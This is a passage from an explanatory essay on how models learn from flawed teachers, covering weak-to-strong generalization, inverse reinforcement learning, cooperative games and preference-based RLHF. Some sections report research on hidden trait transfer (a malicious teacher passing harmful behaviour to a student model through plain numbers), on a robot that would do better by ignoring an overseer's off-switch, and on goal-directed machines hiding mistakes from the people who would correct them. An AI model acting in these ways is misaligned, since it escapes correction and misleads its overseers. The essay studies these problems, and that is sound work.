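OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors as teachers for InstructGPT, a model described in a 2022 paper. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13,000 prompts. Even after screening, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better.

Developers soon found that careful selection could matter more than quantity. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) fine-tuned a large model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people often liked the model's answers as much as those of much more heavily trained models. In a smaller test, a model trained on 2,000 internet forum answers filtered for quality produced answers that scored 3.83 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.33 for a model trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers from the same forum. The same year, Meta's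 Llama 2 team set aside millions of examples from outside sources in favour of 27,540 that it had commissioned and checked. The team also found that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, and moved more of its human effort from writing answers to comparing them.

A common practice now is to have a model write many answers to each prompt, keep the one that a reward model or an automatic check scores highest, and use it as the demonstration. This is the same idea as training on the best 75% of flights, except that a model can easily write another hundred answers, while getting more flights means having the amateurs fly again. The scoring is then the weak point, because answers with a mistake that the reward model or check can't detect pass every time, and the mistake becomes a constant error in the training data.

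### Strong students of weak teachers

Alignment researchers have a particular reason to worry about flawed teachers, because people may eventually have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a version of this problem that they could study right away. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they replaced the human with a small model:

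1. Train a weak model on correct answers to a task.
2. Have it label new questions, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a much stronger model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see what it could have achieved.

They measured the result by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher).

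If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has made up half the difference between the teacher and the strong model.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On language tasks, simple fine-tuning often recovered between a fifth and a half of the gap. When the researchers changed the loss to favor the student's own confident answers over the teacher's labels, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered nearly 80%. On reward modeling for chat, the task closest to what alignment needs, simple fine-tuning recovered only about 10%.

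Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explained part of this in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved, for squared errors and under certain conditions on the student, that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher.

For example, the person pressing on the workpiece has a mean squared error of 5. With enough readings, a student that can only choose one constant force settles on 9 newtons. The mean squared difference between that force and her readings is 4, so the student's own error is 5 − 4 = 1. The improvement of 4 is exactly the amount by which the student fails to reproduce what she did. A student flexible enough to copy every variation in her force would gain nothing, and in OpenAI's experiments, students that trained for longer did start to copy their teachers' mistakes.

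Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may be harder for a strong model to overcome than a small model's errors. A strong model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing what mistakes people make, so it could easily learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. The errors would then be like the constant offset in the force. The large recoveries on language tasks are therefore encouraging evidence that a strong model can overcome random mistakes, but weak evidence that it can overcome misconceptions people share.

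The paper frames its problem mainly as one of learning from noisy labels, semi-supervised learning and distillation, and its experiments don't build on the work on bad teachers, the helicopter method or T-REX. This looks like rediscovery, though borrowing much directly would probably have been hard, because those methods depend on a measurable path or a robot that can practise, while the OpenAI students rely on knowledge they already had.

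### Faults that pass to the student

Distillation raises the opposite concern, that a student will pick up more of its teacher's traits than anyone intended. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data contained only numbers.

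A harmful trait passed to the student in the same way when the teacher was a model that had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of a set of neutral questions, while models trained on an ordinary model's numbers almost never did.

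The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher differs from the student's starting point by one small training step, then training the student to match the teacher's output on any data at all moves it in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The theorem covers a much simpler case than the experiments, but it shows a way for faults to spread that robotics hardly had to consider, since a human teacher and a robot don't start out as copies of each other. Filtering out bad demonstrations, the standard remedy in robotics, doesn't prevent this because no single example looks bad.

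On-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades text that the student wrote, can also pass on errors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, measured this by planting a mistake. The task was to give a score to each of eight items in a list. They trained teachers to end the list after the seventh item about a fifth of the time, a mistake the students almost never made by themselves. The researchers tried both the forward loss, which penalises leaving out what the teacher might write, and the reverse loss, which penalises writing what the teacher would not. This table shows how often the teacher made the mistake, and by how many percentage points the students' rate rose:

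| Student | Teacher's error rate | Ordinary distillation | On-policy, forward | On-policy, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Ordinary distillation, which is behavioural cloning, copied the mistake almost exactly as often as the teacher made it. The reverse loss seemed to block it. The reason lies in how strongly each loss pushes the student at the moment of decision. If the teacher makes the mistake with probability q and the student with probability p, the push is roughly proportional to

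- q − p for the forward loss
- p(1 − p) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] for the reverse loss.

With q at 20% and p at 0.07%, the forward loss pushes the student about fifty times as hard as the reverse loss does. Under the reverse loss, the student hardly ever ends the list early, so the teacher's higher probability for doing so hardly ever affects training. Li and colleagues checked this explanation by strengthening the reverse loss at that one decision to match the forward loss, and the students then learned the mistake.

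The protection mostly delays the error rather than preventing it. When the researchers trained five times longer, three of eight Qwen3 students adopted the error at about the teacher's rate. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original training time. This also limits what the reverse loss can teach, because a student is just as slow to learn a good habit it never shows as a bad one.

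Standard tests can miss the inherited mistake. Developers often test a model on its most probable answer, and if a model gets the ending wrong a fifth of the time, the correct ending is still the most probable. Li and colleagues saw the mistake in Qwen3 only when they sampled its words at random according to their probabilities, which is how chat models usually generate text.

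## Can a machine work out what the teacher wants instead of copying?

A learner that copies actions also copies the mistakes in them, and it has little to guide it when its surroundings change. If it knew what the teacher was trying to achieve, it could avoid the mistakes and work out new actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the teacher's goal from demonstrations by looking for a reward function that would explain them. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) worked out three methods for solving it.

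The simplest case has a finite list of situations, a teacher who always takes the best action, and a learner that knows where every action leads. Let R be a list of rewards, one for each situation. Let P\* be the table of probabilities that the teacher's action leads from each situation to each other one, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The teacher's behaviour is optimal exactly when

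(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every situation and for every other action a. Here I is the identity matrix and γ the discount on later rewards. The part (I − γP\*)⁻¹R gives the total future reward from each situation if the teacher carries on as usual. Multiplying it by P\* − Pₐ compares the futures that the teacher's action leads to with the futures that action a leads to. The condition therefore means that the teacher could never gain by doing something else for one step.

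A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition whatever the teacher does, as does a reward of five everywhere. Many rewards that look more sensible also meet it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell chose among them. They preferred rewards under which the teacher's action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which tends to leave only a few situations with any reward. These preferences exclude the constant rewards, but they are a matter of taste, and the teacher may have many aims that aren't clear-cut.

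### Two rewards that explain the same lesson

Suppose that the owner in the dishwasher example puts the white plates in the machine and washes the red-handled knife by hand. Consider two reward functions that might explain this. Both give one point for each item that goes in the machine and nothing for an item washed by hand. Reward A takes off three points if an item in the machine is red, and reward B takes off three points if it can rust. The scores for putting each item in the machine are:

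| Item | Reward A (avoid red) | Reward B (avoid rust) |
|---|---|---|
| White plate | 1 | 1 |
| Red-handled knife, which rusts | −2 | −2 |
| Black cast-iron pan | 1 | −2 |
| Red plastic bowl | −2 | 1 |

The lesson covered only the plate and the knife, and both rewards lead to the same choices for those. A robot that settled on reward A would make no mistakes until somebody bought a cast-iron pan, which it would wrongly put in the dishwasher. Watching the owner deal with the pan once would correct this, because it would give the robot information that repeats of the original lesson could not.

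Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They also show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant, if the teacher's choices vary at random in a particular, known way. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. A reward that adds a point when the robot enters the pantry and subtracts it when the robot leaves has no effect on the total for a round trip, so it doesn't change what the robot should do, unlike the difference between red and rust.

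### Matching the teacher without finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a method for learning a task without identifying the true reward. Their example was driving, which requires balancing speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else. Although both could drive, they doubted that they could write down the right weights for these factors.

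"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that an engineer has listed, such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car". If φ(s) is the vector of features in situation s and w is the vector of unknown weights, the reward is w · φ(s). For a policy π, μ(π) is the expected total of each feature over a run, with later moments discounted, so the policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π). If the learner's feature totals are within a distance ε of the teacher's, their expected rewards differ by at most ε for any w of length at most 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the teacher on the teacher's own reward without knowing the weights.

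The method gets the totals to match in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its totals, and go back to step 2.

In each round, the computer finds something the teacher still does better than the learner and trains the learner on it. At the end, a person can pick the best of the policies, or the computer can mix them by choosing one at random before each run. The number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee depends on the number of features, not on the number of situations, which is usually far larger.

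Abbeel and Ng tested this in a simulated car on a motorway, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. In a careful style that favoured the right lane, the teacher spent 59.8% of the time in that lane and the learner 60.4%, and both had almost no collisions. When the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the teacher was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. In a third style, the teacher stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learner drove the same way, but the weights behind its policy included a small positive reward for collisions, which the teacher had never sought.

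That stray reward did no harm on this road, but the method's guarantee applies only to the world in which the teacher gave the demonstration. In the dishwasher lesson, a robot can match the owner's totals by keeping out the one knife that is both red and liable to rust, but it can't work out from those totals what to do with the pan and the bowl. A learner that matches a teacher's totals will also have accidents as often as she does.

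### Allowing for imperfect teachers

Real demonstrations are rarely optimal for any sensible reward, because people take wrong turnings. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated good behaviour as likely instead of certain. Many different mixtures of behaviour have the same feature totals as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, which statisticians call the one with maximum entropy. If every action has a predictable result, this leads to a simple formula. The probability of a whole path ζ is

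P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z,

where f(ζ) is the path's feature totals, w the weights, and Z the sum of exp(w · f) over all the possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely. A path that scores one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores two points more is about 7.4 times as likely. An occasional bad route no longer contradicts the model.

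Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The weight on motorways goes up if the teachers use them more than the current weights predict, and down if they use them less. When the predicted total for every feature equals the teachers' total, the learner has achieved the same match as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but it now has a single policy with definite probabilities.

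Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS data covered more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described a route, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers then gave the model the start and end of new trips. In 53.0% of trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance the driver covered. Predicting the fastest route did so in 43.1% of trips, and an earlier method that applied the exponential formula to each turn separately did so in about 50%. That earlier method can also wrongly give equally good routes different probabilities. If three such routes lead to the same place and two of them share their first road, it gives the third route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each.

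Researchers nevertheless often use the formula for single choices, since it is convenient. In this form it is the *Boltzmann model* of a noisily rational person, named after the physicist whose equation it resembles. If Q(a) is how much total reward the person can expect after action a, she chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / [sum of exp(βQ) over all the actions].

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high β she nearly always chooses the best option. Under either reward in the dishwasher example, washing the knife by hand is two points better than putting it in the machine, so she would wash it by hand 73% of the time with β at 0.5, 88% with β at 1, and over 99% with β at 3. (The comparison model in RLHF has the same form.) The formula accounts for random mistakes, which become rarer the more points they lose, but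 not for a mistake she makes nearly every time.

### Machines that are unsure of their objective

Russell later made this line of research the basis of a general approach to AI safety. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that giving a capable machine a fixed objective is dangerous because people will leave something out of it, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He proposed instead that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

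Uncertainty would also give the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot lets her decide and she always decides correctly, the average is 6. But if she decided wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot would expect to do better by ignoring her. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, analysed choices like this one.

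Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned the general idea into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. A robot that watches someone make her morning coffee should therefore learn to make coffee for her, rather than try to get coffee for itself, as it would if inverse reinforcement learning were taken literally. The game also drops the assumption that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who does the task as well as she can may be a worse teacher than one who adapts her actions to the learner.

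In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot then makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
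| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

If she were working alone, she would do best to make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below one half. Its average guess is then 0.25, so it would choose to make 90 staples. If she makes one of each, and the robot understands that she is teaching, it can infer that she values the two about equally. This choice reduces the value of her own output by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's by more than 4. The same reasoning favours one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

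This idea clearly passed from robotics to alignment partly through the same people. Russell and Abbeel, who had helped found inverse reinforcement learning, co-wrote the 2016 paper, as did Anca Dragan, who worked on how robots interact with people. The example is only partly reassuring because it assumes that the person plays her part perfectly and that the robot knows how she plays it.

### When does behaviour reveal a mistake?

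In 2015 Paul Christiano, then a theoretical computer science researcher who wrote about alignment, published a post called "The easy goal inference problem is still hard". In the easy version of the problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible circumstance, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano argued that nobody knew how to solve even this version.

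People make mistakes, so a machine that infers their goals also needs a model of their mistakes. Checking predictions, which improves models in most of science, isn't enough here, because a model can predict a person's behavior perfectly and still be wrong about the person's goals. Suppose that a chess player always falls for a certain trap. "She wants to win and overlooks the trap" and "she wants to win, except in this position, where she wants to lose a rook" predict exactly the same moves. A program can imitate her without choosing between these explanations, but it has to choose if it is supposed to help her win. The same is true of any machine that is meant to surpass its teacher.

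Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018). They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wishes into behaviour, including all her biases. A pair fits if p applied to R produces her actual behaviour, π. Many absurd pairs fit any behaviour at all:

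- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational and always does the worst thing by her own standard, and what she hates most is doing what she does.
- She wants nothing, and her behaviour ignores her wishes anyway.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't help. Let K stand for the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Anyone who has the true planner and the true reward can run one on the other and get the behaviour, so

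K(π) ≤ K(true pair) + a small constant.

And anyone who has a description of the behaviour can write down each of the absurd pairs with a few more lines of code, so

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these mean that an absurd pair is at most slightly more complicated than the true one. It may well be much simpler, because the true pair also has to specify where her wishes end and her errors begin, which her behaviour alone does not show. Reversing every sign in the true pair gives another pair of almost the same complexity, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants and always fails to get it. More observations cannot solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

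### What it takes to get round the theorem

The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but a machine might still learn them from behaviour if it also had some assumption about people. People usually manage to work out one another's values despite the same ambiguity, presumably because they assume that others resemble them. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the assumption has to be, and whether a machine could learn most of it.

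Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Abbeel and Dragan, tested the second possibility in a 2019 paper, "On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference". Their demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some overvalued quick rewards, and others misjudged how likely they were to succeed. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn the bias from the demonstrations. The demonstrations alone were not enough, however. In one version, the researchers also revealed the true reward for some of the tasks. In the other, they started the network off as a nearly optimal planner, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is not too irrational.

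Learning the teacher's bias could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But it meant replacing an exact planner with a neural network that only approximates planning, and this lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on what is already known about human biases. Better planners than those available at the time might change that conclusion, but machines would still need to start with something known or assumed about the teacher.

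Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed in 2016 how a modest assumption about temptation can change what a learner infers. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A learner with the Boltzmann model will probably conclude that she likes doughnuts best. A learner that allows for temptation, by letting nearby rewards count for too much, can also explain her choice by inferring that she would rather have eaten at the café. If she takes a longer route that avoids the shop on other days, the second explanation becomes much more likely. But the researchers still have to judge that the wish she has at a distance should count for more than the wish she has at the shop door, because nothing in her route shows this.

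No such model of human behaviour can be free of errors, so it also matters how much error the method can tolerate. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a mathematical analysis which found that the Boltzmann model is fairly tolerant. Even if people's mistakes follow a quite different pattern, the learner can still arrive at the right behaviour, as long as the best action is always the one people choose most often. The standard models are much less tolerant of a wrong assumption about how heavily people discount the future. The method is therefore reliable for tasks such as folding laundry, which most people do properly most of the time, but much less reliable for saving, dieting or politics, where the usual choice may be a mistake.

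### Rewards from written answers

Inverse reinforcement learning has found a new use in language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that writing text fits the standard description of a decision problem unusually well. Each action adds a token to the text, so its result is known exactly, and only the reward is missing. Developers usually get the reward from human comparisons or automatic checks, but they might also be able to infer one from the example answers they use for supervised fine-tuning.

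Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that supervised fine-tuning is itself a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. Under their assumptions, the probability that a fine-tuned model gives to a token satisfies

log π(token | text) = reward + V(text with the token) − V(text without it),

where V is the value of having reached that point in the text. The V terms cancel along an answer, like the point for entering and leaving the pantry, so the log probability can serve as a reward for each token. Used directly, it has a serious fault. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every extra token costs something and the model learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the log probability from a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. If the second half of training raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, its reward is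 log 2, or about 0.7. If training lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward is about −1.1.

In one example, the researchers changed a correct overtime calculation so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed much the same elsewhere, so it located the error more precisely than a single score for the whole answer would. They then used this reward to train four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, on the same 100,000 examples used for fine-tuning. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the new answers over those from fine-tuning alone in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test. Without the subtraction, the rate was about 50% or lower.

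*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same reward but compared the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning. Mistral-7B's average score over four kinds of test rose from 29.96 to 32.43, though its score for school mathematics barely moved, from 46.5% to 46.9%. Llama 3 8B got much better at following precise instructions, with one measure rising from 28.4% to 41.5%, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 25.7% to 18.3% when it reasoned before answering.

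It may seem strange that a model can improve by training on a reward taken from itself. A formula in a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, helps to explain it. Reinforcement learning for language models normally includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

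(reference model's probability) × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give answers X and Y, and fine-tuning raised the probability of X to 67%. Under Zhang and colleagues' reward, with the fine-tuned model as the reference and β = 1, the best policy gives X a probability of 80%. The reward pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning took it. This is useful if there were too few demonstrations for the model to fully learn the demonstrated behavior, but it would also strengthen a bad habit that the model had begun to learn from them.

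*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) stayed closer to the 2004 method. It described each answer by eight features covering its length, its mix of topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learned to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers using only these features, and answers that looked like demonstrations earned a high reward. The model trained on this reward while the classifier kept retraining on the model's latest answers. Because the classifier is a short formula, a developer can see which features it rewards.

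The demonstrations came in two sets, one for adults and one for children. The following figures show how often a judge preferred each version of a model with 3 billion parameters to the original, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

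The inferred reward worked better added to cloning than in place of it when there were plenty of demonstrations, but with few it did better than cloning even without fine-tuning first. The weights taken from the demonstrations also seem to have mattered, because when the researchers trained the fine-tuned model simply to maximise its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, its win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. The evidence that the inferred reward is better than other ways of reusing demonstrations is weaker. DPO, with the demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own as the rejected ones, reached 82.0% after fine-tuning, and the margins of error overlap.

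Despite the paper's title, the demonstrator was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and another language model judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn more from a stronger model's answers than it would by cloning them, which is a much easier problem than the one Christiano described. The old ambiguity also remains, since Wiliński and colleagues found that answer length could become a shortcut to a high reward. If good answers in the demonstrations happen to be long, the classifier can't determine whether the teacher wanted quality or length, just as the robot couldn't with red and rust.

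## Why did alignment researchers turn from demonstrations to preferences?

Inverse reinforcement learning still needs a person who can do the task, and for some tasks no such person exists. Suppose an engineer wants twenty small robots to spread out and search a building. She can't steer twenty robots at once, so she can't record a demonstration. She would also struggle to write a reward function, because the goal describes the whole swarm but each robot needs a score for its own behaviour. But after watching two attempts, she could easily say which was better.

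Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, give swarm robotics as the motive for a method they had introduced the year before. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot tries out a policy while an expert watches.
2. The expert says whether the attempt was better than the best one so far.
3. The robot updates its estimate of what the expert likes and uses it to choose the next policy.

The estimate is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but no engineer has to list the features. The robot groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters, such as "wall close ahead, wheels turning", and describes each attempt by the share of time it spent in each cluster. It looks for the smallest weights that make every preferred attempt score at least one point higher than the attempt it was compared with. Suppose the first attempt spent 60% of the time stuck against a wall and 40%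 moving, the second spent 20% stuck and 80% moving, and the expert preferred the second. The smallest weights that give the second a one-point lead are −1.25 for being stuck and +1.25 for moving. Experts sometimes contradict themselves, so the method allows a pair to break the rule but adds a penalty when it does.

A robot that relied on these weights alone would not seek out anything new, because a cluster it has never encountered has a weight of zero. The 2011 version therefore added a bonus for attempts unlike the earlier ones. APRIL instead uses all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far and picks the attempt with the best prospects across them. It learned two simulated tasks, driving a weak car out of a valley and planning a cancer treatment, from only a couple of dozen rankings. However, both tasks were small, and neither involved a swarm.

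Two other groups published related methods in 2012. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues had the computer try each possible action in a situation, follow its current policy to the end, and rank the actions by their outcomes. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli kept a probability for each policy the expert might have in mind. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how their program draws two likely policies and runs both from the same starting point, after which the expert judges which run is better. Baram and Mannor's *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2019) later applied ideas from this work to the correspondence problem, so that a person lifting a box by hand could teach a ceiling-mounted robot to lift it.

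### Approval instead of imitation

Christiano became interested in human judgement for a different reason. He worried about machines that pursue goals, because a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the mistake from the people who would correct it. In 2014 he proposed "approval-directed" agents as an alternative. *Abstract approval-direction*, which he wrote about a year later, defines such an agent as one that picks the action its operator would consider good on reflection. He expected an agent that misjudged its operator's approval to do something feeble or silly, which people would notice and fix.

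The operator's ratings have to convey how much worse one action is than another, as well as which is best. Suppose the agent assigns a 1% chance to a bridge collapsing and assumes that the operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If he rates the detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, because it takes only a few extra minutes, its expected rating is slightly above 0.995 and the agent takes it.

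Copying the operator would be simpler, but in 2015 Christiano also wrote about the limits of mimicry. A machine that copies a person has trouble when it can't do what she can, like the robot arm that stopped 10 cm short with the cup, and it doesn't use abilities that she lacks. When the machine seeks approval instead, the operator judges actions it can take. Christiano acknowledged that the quality of such an agent's decisions depends on the operator's judgement as well as its own. He also foresaw that an agent seeking high ratings might find actions that the operator rates highly by mistake.

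### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought learning from comparisons to large neural networks. They wanted to teach tasks for which nobody can easily write a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. They explain in the introduction that demonstrations would not always help because some behaviour is hard for a person to demonstrate, such as that of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human one. So a problem from robotics was an explicit motive for the method now used to train chatbots.

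Their system does three things at once:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The computer cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's attempts. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that she can't compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

The formula that links scores to choices is the one T-REX later borrowed. If r(A) is the reward model's total score for clip A, the person prefers A to B with probability

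P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5, the person should choose A 82% of the time. If she chooses A, the training penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of her answer, is 0.2. If she chooses B, it is 1.7, and training pushes the scores closer together. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. The researchers therefore rescaled the rewards to keep them in a standard range.

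The formula assumes people rarely make mistakes when the choice is easy, but they sometimes press the wrong button on easy questions too. With a gap of six points, the formula gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.25%, so a single slip adds a penalty of 6.0. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the penalty to about 3.0.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
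|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning in most, but never past the first level of Q\*bert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

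Judges needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, so even the Atari games took no more than about five hours of human time. They saw less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. The researchers estimated that, for an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and 5,000 judgements would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

Human judgement sometimes worked better than the official score. In the racing game Enduro, an untrained agent seldom overtakes a car by chance, so it scores almost nothing, but the human judges gave credit for any progress towards passing one. A four-legged robot also learned faster from people who were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. These comparisons are rough, because the researchers ran each task only once with real people. The researchers also judged the backflips themselves, so that result doesn't show that an outsider could have taught backflips.

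Akrour's group had asked its experts to rank whole attempts. Asking about short clips instead meant about a hundred times as many questions but less than ten times as much human time. Single frames worked worse than clips. People were also more consistent at comparing clips than at giving them numerical scores, and on the robot tasks the system learned much better from comparisons.

The method depended on fresh judgements. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped updating the reward model, it captured only part of the intended reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the policy reaching situations unlike those in the early clips. Ross and Bagnell had diagnosed the same problem in behavioural cloning, where it affects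 the policy rather than the reward model. The remedy, collecting new labels as the policy changes, is also close to DAgger's. The 2017 paper cites neither work, so this part looks like a rediscovery.

It doesn't cite Christiano's posts either, and the resulting system is not approval-directed in his sense, because its policy, like any goal-directed learner, is trained to collect as much predicted reward as possible over time. But Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had given safety reasons for preferring judgement to imitation in those posts three years earlier.

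### Why the demonstrations came back

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring anything. An untrained agent that moves at random never reaches the key, so a judge can only compare useless clips. Each comparison also conveys at most one bit of information, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour.

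The policy therefore began by cloning demonstrations recorded by an expert game tester. People or a program then compared clips of the policy's behaviour. The demonstrations stayed in the training data throughout. In one version, the computer also created comparisons by marking the expert's clips as better than the policy's early ones.

The combination did better than imitation alone in seven of nine games, and in two of them, Pong and Enduro, it outscored the human expert. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Training on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, another game that requires long exploration, while even a single demonstrated game usually helped. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert had played rather badly. In most experiments a program judged the clips by the game's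 true score, so the figures for human time assume that people judge about as reliably as the program. Feedback from real people worked as well as the program's in most games but clearly worse in three.

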